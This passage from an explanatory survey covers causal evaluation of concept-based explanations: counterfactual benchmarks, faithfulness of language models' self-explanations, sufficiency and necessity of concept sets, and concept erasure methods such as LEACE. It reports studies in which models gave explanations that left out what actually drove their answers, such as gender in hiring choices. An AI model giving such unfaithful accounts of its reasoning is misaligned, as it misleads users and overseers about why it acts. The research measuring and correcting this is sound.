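| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a pre-trained model's representations | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

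ConceptSHAP ranks concepts only for a whole dataset. It put between 33% and 45% of concept pairs in the right order, depending on the dataset, while fine-tuned matching ordered 78% to 88% correctly. ConceptSHAP divides a model's accuracy among concepts, so its poor match with causal effects is not very surprising.

The size of matching's lead depends heavily on which model is being explained. The matcher is a DeBERTa network fine-tuned to predict the same labels as the explained models. Its error was 0.16 when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CVs, generated counterfactuals had a lower error than matching (0.43 against 0.50), though matching still ordered the changes slightly better.

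### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues argue that generated counterfactuals did well on CEBaB because language models and crowdworkers edit text similarly. If so, a method can score well on CEBaB by imitating human editing. In LIBERTy, a counterfactual has to follow the causal graph. The matched texts come from that graph, whereas Gemini had to guess how one concept affects another.

This is probably part of the answer, but it fits the disease data badly. In that dataset, the disease causes the symptoms, and headache is the only symptom influenced by other symptoms. Changing dizziness or fever should not change anything else, so the edits required little guesswork. Yet generated counterfactuals did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. One plausible cause is that Gemini edited the original post, while GPT-4o wrote the reference version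 from scratch. Ties may also contribute. If several edits leave the output unchanged, the explanation ranks them equally, which counts as a mistake if their true effects differ. That would help explain why order-faithfulness for Llama-3.1 on this dataset was only 0.10, far below the roughly 0.5 expected from random ordering.

Writing the text afresh can also introduce unintended changes. In one of the paper's examples, the intended change is from a low to a medium socioeconomic background, but the new CV also mentions leading teams and increasing client engagement. By LIBERTy's definition, these additions are part of the concept's effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that produces the texts. Someone who wants to know how a hiring model treats applicants from poor backgrounds would probably not count them. Human annotators rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 on average as versions of one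 text by the same person, with CVs rated lowest at 4.1.

The graphs, like the texts, are synthetic. Toker and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter, because the benchmark measures what the explained model does, not how hiring works. That is a good answer to the objection that the graphs are unrealistic, but it doesn't show which method to use elsewhere. Total effects depend on the graph as well as the model, and two benchmarks have ranked generation and matching in opposite orders. A developer with thousands of human-written CVs therefore can't safely assume that the LIBERTy ranking applies to their data. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) offers an alternative to writing the graph by hand. The language model itself picks out the concepts and generates altered texts, and an algorithm infers the graph from the model's predictions.

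### When language models explain themselves

The same comparison applies when language models explain their own answers in words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations referred to skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, but none of its explanations mentioned gender.

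To test this systematically, they have a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with each concept changed or removed. The causal effect of a concept is the distance that the distribution of answers moves,

Σ P(y | x′) log [P(y | x′) / P(y | x)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and the result is averaged over the rewritten questions x′. It is zero if every answer stays as likely as before. The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that credit the concept. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question.

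One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, one checking the oven and the other asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: share citing it | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: share citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
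| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

For GPT-4o, the plain correlation is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they pool information across questions to stabilize the estimates. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the question didn't mention the men's wealth, it was just as ambiguous, and GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. The mention of wealth probably triggered GPT-4o's safety training, which its explanations left out.

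GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never cited wealth, which had a substantial effect. A high correlation can therefore hide the most important omission, so the results for individual concepts are more informative than the score.

On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful, but the 90% interval around each score includes the scores of both other models, so its lead may be noise. All three models are now well out of date.

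The practical risk is clearer in a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but no explanation cited it. Nearly all the explanations cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, found that only 19.2% of 156 symptom concepts in models' explanations drove the answer, compared with 31.8% of anatomical concepts. These figures may be too low, because removing one concept at a time misses concepts that can stand in for each other, like hooves and mane in the zebra classifier. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

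Even when researchers can see a model's internal features, they still need to intervene on them to learn which ones cause its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the sparse-autoencoder features active during a model's written reasoning with those active when it answers directly. The two sets overlapped substantially, but this didn't show that the shared features caused the answer. Some features that did cause the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

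### Training and repairing self-explanations

One way to fix explanations that omit what changed a model's answer is to train the model to mention those factors. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the answer changes. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's view of Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit. They reward the model for mentioning an insertion that changed its answer or leaving out one that didn't.

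They measure success by the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The correlation is then (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 50² = 0.6. Before training, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, scored near zero. After training, Llama-3.1 reached 0.536 for inserted words and 0.664 for hints such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen3 reached 0.404 and 0.607.

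The skill carried over to new datasets but barely to new kinds of insertion. Llama-3.1 scored 0.178 on hints after training on words, but there was no comparable transfer from hints to words, or in either direction with Qwen3. Training models only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer also worked, but these models still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations, so being able to detect an influence is not enough to produce an honest explanation.

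It isn't yet clear how much of the improvement is real. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the answer, but they did not measure how much the answers changed after training, so some of the gain may come from changed decisions. The insertions were also single words and stock phrases, which are much easier to detect in an explanation than a concept such as "work experience".

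The opposite remedy is to keep the explanation and change the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation complete if it cites every concept that affects the answer, and sound if every concept it cites affects the answer. The method deletes the omitted concepts from the question and has the model answer again, so they can no longer influence the answer. In the nursing example, the model would have to choose without knowing the applicants' genders. The method guarantees completeness only if the deletions leave no trace of the omitted concepts and the new explanation cites the same concepts as the old one.

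In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its explanations match the causal effect of each concept. The model recognises emotions from facial muscle movements, and a causal graph specifies which movements should matter for each emotion. Training penalises the model if removing a relevant movement doesn't change its prediction, or if removing an irrelevant one does. On a seven-emotion task, this raised agreement between the model's behaviour and the graph from 0.50 to 0.84. But when the graph came from the data, agreement with the movements actually present in the face stayed at 0.24, no better than without the training. It rose to 0.59 only with a graph based on an established catalogue of facial expressions.

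## What sufficiency and necessity of a concept set mean

Measuring the effect of one concept at a time can miss how concepts work together. In the zebra photograph, erasing only the hooves or only the mane doesn't change the output, but erasing both does. We need to test sets of concepts to describe such cases.

### The definitions

Suppose a model labels an image "zebra", and we can keep or erase each concept in its representation. Canizales and colleagues define two kinds of set:

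- A set is sufficient if the output stays "zebra" whenever we keep every concept in the set, whichever other concepts we erase.
- A set is necessary if we can change the output by erasing concepts in the set while keeping every concept outside it.

Checking these definitions literally is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 300 concepts, testing whether a set of five is sufficient would take 2²⁹⁵ runs. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the model's head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original output into a different one. Each property then takes only one run to test. We erase everything outside the set to test sufficiency, and erase only the set itself to test necessity.

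The shortcut can fail when a concept counts against the output. Suppose a classifier outputs "zebra" whenever it detects stripes, unless it also detects a saddle without a savannah background. For a photograph with all three concepts, the output is "zebra". Stripes alone also give "zebra", so they pass the single run. But restoring the saddle without the savannah changes the output, so stripes are not sufficient under the full definition. Canizales and colleagues report experiments that support their assumption, but it probably doesn't hold exactly in most models, because concepts often count against a class, as "coffee-table" did against "bedroom".

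Keeping only a set of concepts means erasing its complement (all the other concepts), so one run tests both sets. The kept set is sufficient if the output stays the same, and the erased set is necessary if it changes. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when its complement is not necessary. This also holds without the monotonicity assumption, because a set fails to be sufficient only if erasing some of the other concepts changes the output, and those other concepts then form a necessary set.

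### The zebra example solved

The zebra classifier, which requires stripes and at least one of hooves or mane, is monotonic and has only three concepts, so we can do every run. The photograph shows all three:

| Concepts kept | Concepts erased | Output |
|---|---|---|
| stripes, hooves, mane | none | zebra |
| stripes, hooves | mane | zebra |
| stripes, mane | hooves | zebra |
| hooves, mane | stripes | not zebra |
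| stripes | hooves, mane | not zebra |
| hooves | stripes, mane | not zebra |
| mane | stripes, hooves | not zebra |
| none | stripes, hooves, mane | not zebra |

The first three rows give the sufficient sets in the left column, and the other five give the necessary sets in the middle column. Many of these sets are not minimal, meaning we can remove a concept and the set will still be sufficient or necessary. The minimal sufficient sets are {stripes, hooves} and {stripes, mane}, which are the abductive explanations of this output. The minimal necessary sets are {stripes} and {hooves, mane}, which are the contrastive explanations. Neither hooves alone nor the mane alone is sufficient or necessary.

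The explanation {stripes, hooves} passes both tests because the model still predicts "zebra" when only these two concepts are kept, and stops predicting it when they are erased. But the set passes the necessity test only because it contains stripes, and it leaves out the mane, which could have replaced the hooves. So a set can pass both tests even if it includes concepts that aren't indispensable and omits some that are relevant.

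The full vocabulary also passes both tests whenever erasing everything changes the output. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) similarly notes that a whole language model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does. Sufficiency and necessity are therefore informative only for reasonably small sets.

### Why deleting one concept at a time misses causes

If we erase the zebra's concepts one at a time, the output changes only when we erase the stripes. But the stripes alone don't produce the original output, so it doesn't depend only on them.

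Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this mistake to the common assumption that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. When each of several causes could produce the effect without the others, none meets this condition. Methods that intervene on one part of a network at a time therefore systematically miss them.

This can happen even when concepts aren't close substitutes. Suppose each of three concepts adds 1 to a score, and the model outputs "zebra" if the score is at least 2. In a photograph with all three, erasing any single concept leaves the output unchanged, so every concept looks irrelevant. Yet any two together are both sufficient and necessary. The last layer of a classifier adds up contributions in a similar way, so the problem may be common.

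One remedy is to test a concept after erasing others. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used this approach on a circuit in a language model. For each component v of the circuit C, the researchers looked for a set K of other components that makes the following difference large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

where F measures performance on the circuit's task. In the zebra example, F is 1 for "zebra" and 0 otherwise. If K is empty, the mane scores 0. If K contains the hooves, removing the mane as well takes F from 1 to 0, so the mane scores 1. The hard part is finding the right K, because the number of candidates doubles with every additional concept or component.

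### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these patterns as logic gates. An AND gate is active only when all its inputs are present, an OR gate is active when at least one is, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share. The type of gate determines which inputs we have to keep or remove:

| Gate | To preserve the full effect, keep | To destroy the effect, remove |
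|---|---|---|
| AND | every input | any one input |
| OR | any one input | every input |
| ADDER | every input | every input |

The zebra classifier is an AND gate whose inputs are stripes and the output of an OR gate for hooves and mane. We have to keep stripes and either hooves or mane to preserve the "zebra" prediction, and we can destroy it by removing either stripes or both hooves and mane. This gives the same four minimal sets as the eight runs.

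Most methods for finding circuits start from the intact model and disrupt its connections one by one. Chen and colleagues prove that this approach finds complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Starting from a disrupted model and restoring connections finds complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. They recommend combining the two approaches.

Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, but the OR gate in the zebra classifier does not. If we erase all three concepts and then restore just one, the output is never "zebra". Deleting only the hooves or only the mane doesn't change the output because the other remains, and restoring only one of them doesn't change it because the stripes are absent. Testing each concept separately would therefore miss the hooves and mane, even if we combined deletion with restoration.

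Chen and colleagues also tested the gates in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by supplying the recipient's name. In AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. In ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. In OR gates, removing one had little effect, but this partly follows from their method, which classified connections as OR when the search by disruption did not pick them out. More informatively, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. This suggests that many OR gates do connect backups.

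Even testing every set does not show which of several possible causes produced the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she were a man, the bank would check her score and still reject her. If her credit were good, the bank would still reject her without checking it. Her gender and her credit are each sufficient for the rejection, and only changing both would reverse it, so the set tests give the same result for both, even though the bank never checked her credit.

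To separate the two causes, Urbaniak and colleagues follow an approach that changes a person's gender while holding intermediate events fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check, and a man who had not failed one would have received the loan, so her gender caused the rejection. The same problem arises with the version of the zebra classifier that checks for hooves only if there is no mane.

### Two meanings of "completeness"

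In circuit research, "completeness" originally meant that a circuit contains everything relevant to the task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives the test as a formula. For any part K of the circuit C, removing K from the circuit and from the whole model M should have nearly the same result, so this difference should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose we treat {stripes, hooves} as a circuit for "zebra", and let K be the hooves. Removing K leaves the circuit with only stripes, so it no longer produces "zebra". The whole classifier still produces "zebra" without K because it has the mane. The two outputs differ by 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

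There are too many choices of K to test them all, so Chen and colleagues remove the entire circuit from the model and measure how much performance on the task falls. This is a test of necessity, and it is much weaker than testing every K. Both {stripes, hooves} and {stripes} pass it, although each leaves out relevant concepts. *Bigram Subnetworks* points out that a circuit with every relevant part must be both necessary and sufficient, but the zebra example shows that a set can be both and still leave out relevant concepts.

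Yeh and colleagues define "completeness" as how much of a model's accuracy a surrogate can recover from the concept scores, which is a kind of sufficiency. Stripes alone recover only part of that accuracy, even though removing them always stops the model from outputting "zebra". A "complete" explanation might therefore be one whose concepts are enough to recover the output, or one whose concepts the model needs to produce it.

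### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The set tests give a yes-or-no answer for one image. Pearl's probabilities of causation measure how often a cause is necessary or sufficient across many cases. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them as follows:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, among cases where both occurred.
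- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the effect would have occurred with the cause, among cases where neither occurred.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, among all cases, that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

Suppose stripes, hooves and mane are each present half the time, independently of one another. To find the PN of the mane, we look at images with a mane and the output "zebra". All of them have stripes, and half also have hooves. Removing the mane changes the output only for those without hooves, so PN is 1/2.

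For PS, we look at images with no mane and the output "not zebra". Three equally common combinations fit: stripes only, hooves only, and neither. Adding a mane produces "zebra" only for the image with stripes, so PS is 1/3. PNS is the share of all images in which the output depends on the mane. These are the images with stripes but no hooves, so PNS is 1/4.

| Concept | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
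| Stripes | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Hooves | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Mane | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Tian and Pearl give an identity that we can use to check these numbers:

PNS = P(cause and effect both present) × PN + P(both absent) × PS

For the mane, this is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4.

Unlike the test of single deletions, PN assigns some necessity to the hooves and mane, because some zebras in this population lack one or the other. But PN depends heavily on the population. If 90% of images had hooves, the PN of the mane would fall from 1/2 to 1/10 with the same classifier. For the photograph that shows all three concepts, the mane is still unnecessary.

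We can calculate these probabilities without interventions if adding the cause never prevents the effect and nothing confounds the two. PNS is then the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without the cause. For the mane, this is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, as before. But if the dataset contains only zebras and salmon, the same calculation for hooves gives 1 − 0 = 1. The true value is 0, because removing a zebra's hooves leaves the mane, and adding hooves to a salmon doesn't give it stripes. Confounding between concepts is common in real data, so evaluators of explanations should intervene where they can.

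*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains time-series models, extends the probabilities from single causes to whole sets. It compares the model's output when we keep only the set with its output when we keep only the complement. If the three kinds of zebra that the classifier accepts are equally common, {stripes, hooves} has a PNS of 2/3. Removing the set always changes the output, but keeping the set alone preserves it only for the two kinds with hooves.

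*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines PNS for a region of inputs, such as all images with a mane. It is the share of inputs inside the region that give the output, multiplied by the share of inputs outside it that don't. For the mane, this is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. This is more than the 1/4 above because the measure compares separate images instead of the same image with and without a mane, so it also counts differences due to stripes and hooves.

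### Applying the probability of sufficiency to concepts

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) adapts PS to image classifiers. The framework combines the classifier, a causal model of how concepts influence one another, and a generator that edits an image to match new concept values. PS is the probability that a given change of concept would change the prediction. A local explanation uses the PS for one image, while a global explanation averages it over images that share a prediction and lack the new concept value.

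One test of this used photographs of celebrities and a classifier that predicts whether a person is young. Among people whom the classifier labelled young, giving them grey hair changed the prediction to "old" with a probability of 0.318, compared with 0.002 for giving them glasses. The effect of grey hair was larger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181), which could reveal a bias worth investigating.

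Changing a person's actual age from young to old had a PS of 0.972 overall, but only 0.121 for one photograph. In the causal model, age can affect grey hair and glasses, so the generator produced several older versions of the person in that photograph. The classifier labelled every version with grey hair or glasses "old". But by far the most likely version had neither, and the classifier still labelled it "young".

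PS can disagree sharply with TCAV, which measures how often a small step towards a concept raises a class's logit. For an attractiveness classifier, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 for women the classifier had labelled unattractive. But among the young women in this group, adding arched eyebrows had only a 0.034 probability of changing the label. A small step can raise the logit in almost every image without changing the prediction. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV score may also reflect other concepts correlated with arched eyebrows.

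These probabilities describe how to get a different output, so they explain the original one only indirectly. For a yes-or-no concept, sufficiency for the new output is closely linked to necessity for the original one. If adding grey hair is sufficient to change "young" to "old", then the absence of grey hair was necessary for "young". This link may not hold when a concept has more than two values. Changing black hair to grey might be sufficient to change the prediction, but black hair was not necessary if brown hair would have given the original prediction too.

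The results also depend on the generator. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that its images with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have affected some predictions. The generator also treats age as either young or old, so it can make someone near the boundary look older or younger while changing another concept. The explanation would then wrongly attribute the change in prediction to that concept.

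Other researchers use the same terms for different properties. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a model to satisfy "necessity", by which they mean that replacing an absent concept's representation with one that signals its presence should leave the output unchanged. The zebra classifier violates this, because adding a mane to an animal with only stripes changes the output to "zebra". Pearl would count that case towards the mane's probability of sufficiency. So a model that does well on this "necessity" may have concepts with a low PS and need not have concepts with a high PN.

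### Three senses of "sufficient"

Apart from PS, researchers call an explanation sufficient in at least three senses. Yeh and colleagues require that one can recover the model's outputs over a whole dataset from the concept scores. Canizales and colleagues require that keeping the concepts and erasing the rest of an image preserves the output for that image. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, require that every input with the property cited in the explanation get the same output.

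Their example is a classifier that identifies the type of landscape in a photograph. It labels one image "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". For this explanation to be sufficient, the classifier must label every other image with a zebra "savannah" too, including those it explains differently, such as by "contains a baobab tree". Dasgupta and colleagues measure the degree of sufficiency as

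P(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the property cited for x)

where x is the explained image and x′ is another image drawn from the data. They distinguish this from consistency, which compares only images that receive the same explanation. Suppose 100 images contain zebras. The classifier labels 80 of them "savannah" because they contain a zebra, and the other 20 "tundra" because they contain snow. The explanation "contains a zebra" is then perfectly consistent, but its sufficiency is only 0.8.

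A concept can be sufficient in one of the three senses but not in the others. Suppose the classifier outputs "savannah" when an image has no snow and contains a zebra or a baobab. For a photograph with both, keeping only the zebra preserves the output, so the zebra is sufficient under intervention. It is not fully sufficient in Dasgupta and colleagues' sense, because a zebra in a snowy zoo gets a different label. It is also not enough to recover the outputs over a dataset, because many savannah images contain a baobab but no zebra.

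Conversely, in a dataset of only zebras and salmon, hooves are enough to recover every output of the zebra classifier, and every image with hooves gets the label "zebra". Hooves therefore pass the tests of Yeh and colleagues and of Dasgupta and colleagues, but keeping only the hooves in a zebra photograph does not preserve the output. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the data and recommend reassessing an explanation wherever people use it. For example, an animal classifier's explanation that ignores marsupials might be good enough in North America but not in Australia.

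## How a concept is removed from a model's representation

Unlike the zebra classifier, real networks have no switches for single concepts, so every test of sufficiency or necessity depends on how the experimenter removes concepts. Canizales and colleagues define ideal removal as setting the removed concept's score to zero without changing any other concept's score. They acknowledge that in practice erasure methods may also change the other scores, mainly because concept vectors overlap. If the vectors for "striped" and "savannah" point in partly the same direction, moving a representation away from one usually moves it away from the other too.

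### Editing pixels or activations

One option is to remove the concept from the image. ACE paints over the relevant pixels in grey, MCD fills them in with plausible scenery (inpainting), and HU-MCD masks them so that the network largely ignores the area. None of these edits affects only the concept. Greying out a zebra's stripes also hides most of its body and leaves a grey patch in the shape of a zebra. Inpainting avoids the patch but may add a new concept, such as grass. Some concepts, such as "black-and-white photograph", have no specific location in the image.

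Another option is to replace values inside the network, which researchers call ablation. Miller and colleagues describe four kinds of replacement:

- zeros
- activations from a run in which the experimenter adds random noise to the input
- the mean activation over a set of inputs
- the activation from one other input, known as a resampled value

Replacing part of a model's representation with zeros or noise can push the model far outside its normal range. Means and resampled values keep it closer, but they remove only the information that varies among the chosen inputs. For example, GPT-2 should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". If the replacement values come from similar sentences with other names, they still carry the information that a name comes next, which zeros would remove.

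### Erasing one concept in two dimensions

Ablation usually replaces a whole component, which may encode many concepts. Concept erasure is more targeted because it uses what is known about a particular concept to edit the representation. Suppose a representation is (2, 1), the concept vector for "striped" is (1, 0) and the one for "savannah" is (0.6, 0.8). If we score each concept by projecting the representation onto its vector, both score 2, since 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

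The table shows four ways to erase "striped". Simple projection subtracts the part of the representation that lies along the concept vector. Canizales and colleagues propose the orthogonal method and also use SpLiCE-style erasure, which is based on the sparse decompositions of Bhalla and colleagues. The last method, from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), gives a result that depends on a dataset, so its row uses invented data.

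| Method | Edited representation | "Striped" score | "Savannah" score | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simple projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Orthogonal method | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| SpLiCE-style erasure | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

Simple projection removes "striped" but also cuts "savannah" from 2 to 0.8. If the output changes, we can't tell whether removing "striped" or weakening "savannah" caused it.

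### The orthogonal method

The orthogonal method looks for the representation r that has exactly the scores we want and is as close as possible to the original z. The solution is

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC

The columns of C are the concept vectors, so Cᵀz lists the current scores. The vector t lists the target scores, which are zero for erased concepts and unchanged for the rest. G measures how much the concept vectors overlap, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, Cᵀz − t is (2, 0), and the formula gives (0, 2.5). This preserves the "savannah" score but moves the representation farther from the original.

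The representation must move much farther when the concepts are near-synonyms. If the second vector were (0.99, 0.14), almost the same as the first, preserving its score would require moving the representation to about (0, 15).

Sometimes no representation has the required scores. Suppose we add a third concept with the vector (0, 1), which scores 1. Erasing "striped" requires a representation of the form (0, y), and preserving the other two scores requires both 0.8y = 2 and y = 1, which no value of y satisfies. The formula then returns a compromise, (0.36, 1.48), in which "striped" still scores 0.36. Canizales and colleagues use at most 300 concepts, so they may avoid this problem. Bhalla and colleagues' vocabulary has 15,000 concepts in a space of 512 dimensions, which makes such conflicts unavoidable.

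The method also falls short of the ideal because Canizales and colleagues define scores as cosines, but the formula preserves projections. In the example, the cosine for "savannah" falls from 0.89 to 0.8, exactly as it does with simple projection, because (0, 1) and (0, 2.5) point in the same direction. The fault is fairly mild because the method multiplies all the cosines it should preserve by the same factor, which keeps their order.

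A more serious problem for sufficiency tests is that the method changes the representation only along combinations of the concept vectors, so it leaves in place anything the vocabulary doesn't cover. Suppose we erase all but two of 300 concepts and the output stays the same. The two concepts may be sufficient, or the output may have come from the part of the representation that the concepts don't cover.

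### SpLiCE-style erasure

SpLiCE-style erasure has the opposite fault, because it discards the part of the representation that Bhalla and colleagues' weighted sum of concept vectors doesn't capture. It sets the erased concept's weight to zero and adds up the other terms. Ignoring the penalty that keeps the number of terms small, the representation (2, 1) is 1.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8), and erasing the first concept leaves (0.75, 1).

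If scores are weights, this edit meets the ideal, because "striped" goes from 1.25 to 0 and "savannah" stays at 1.25. It doesn't if scores are projections, since the score for "striped" is then still nonzero and the score for "savannah" changes. The two definitions differ on whether the overlap between the vectors counts as part of "savannah", and the geometry alone doesn't determine whether it should.

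Rebuilding the representation can change the model's output before anyone erases a concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that their reconstructions were often no closer to the original in cosine similarity than reconstructions from a vocabulary of random vectors. Classification accuracy fell much less, so they suggest that most of the lost information has no meaning people could name. But Canizales and colleagues had to drop the method for VGG19, an older image classifier, because rebuilding alone often changed its prediction. A fair test should therefore compare the erased version with the rebuilt one rather than the original.

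Bhalla and colleagues checked for side effects by removing "glasses" and "eyewear" from the representations of celebrity photographs. CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 with the rebuilt representation to 0.69 after the removal, while its accuracy on gender fell from 0.97 to 0.96. With a classifier trained on the concept weights, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender. They call the removal surgical, and the side effects are small, but the removal may be incomplete. If half of the test photographs showed glasses, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so 0.69 would mean that some information about glasses remained, perhaps under related concepts such as "sunglasses".

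### LEACE

LEACE uses examples labelled as having or lacking the concept. Its aim is that no linear predictor can do better at detecting the concept than one that always gives the same answer, for any of a broad class of error measures that includes those normally used in training. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the average representation is the same with and without the concept. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For one yes-or-no concept, their formula simplifies to

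r = z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average representation, δ is the difference between the averages with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the representation vary together.

Suppose the second entry measures an image's brightness, which averages zero and is unrelated to stripes. The first entry is brightness plus 1 for striped images and brightness minus 1 for the others, and the two groups are the same size. Simple projection would delete the whole first entry, including the brightness. LEACE subtracts only the 1 that comes from the stripes, which gives (1, 1). "Striped" still has a projection of 1, but that number reflects only brightness. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simple projection is the best eraser in LEACE's sense if the entries are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance, which is rarely true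 of a real network.

Making the averages equal does not remove all information about the concept, though. Suppose that after the edit three quarters of striped images have a value of 1 and the rest have −3, while all other images have 0. The averages are equal, yet a rule that calls anything above 0.5 "striped" is right for 75% of striped images and all non-striped images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that a linear score can still rank images by a concept after such an edit. This matters because a classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, and that comparison is a kind of threshold. Later layers can also pick up nonlinear patterns. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear detector without damaging the representation is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

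LEACE can also remove other concepts that tend to occur with the target. If most striped animals in the data stand on savannah, the difference between the averages includes savannah, and the edit removes part of it. A variant called SPLINCE limits this damage by preserving the covariance between the representation and the labels of the main task. But it is sometimes hard to say what counts as damage. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Since gender is evidence about profession, removing only gender could cause such a drop.

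### Kumar and Ahuja's objections

Kumar and Ahuja, whose SURF measure avoids deletion, object that no baseline value is certain to represent a concept's absence. Zero is the usual choice, but it isn't guaranteed to remove the whole concept and leave the others unchanged. Averaging over the values a feature could realistically take is more accurate but requires a lot of computation.

Concept scores can be negative in the explanations of Canizales and colleagues. One explanation of why a model recognised ships combines "bay" with a positive score and "countryside" with a negative one. Setting the "countryside" score to zero is meant to erase the concept, but it adds some of the concept by moving the representation towards it.

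Kumar and Ahuja also object that an edited representation may be unlike any the model produces in normal use. Training does not control how a network responds to such representations, so its response may be a poor guide to how it processes real images. They cite research in which an attacker changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features in realistic ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push representations outside their natural range. This can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network behaves in the region where the edited representation falls.

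The objection is strongest for sufficiency tests, which may erase hundreds of concepts at once. A test might keep only stripes and hooves, for example, but no real photograph contains only those two concepts.

### Using means and resampled values

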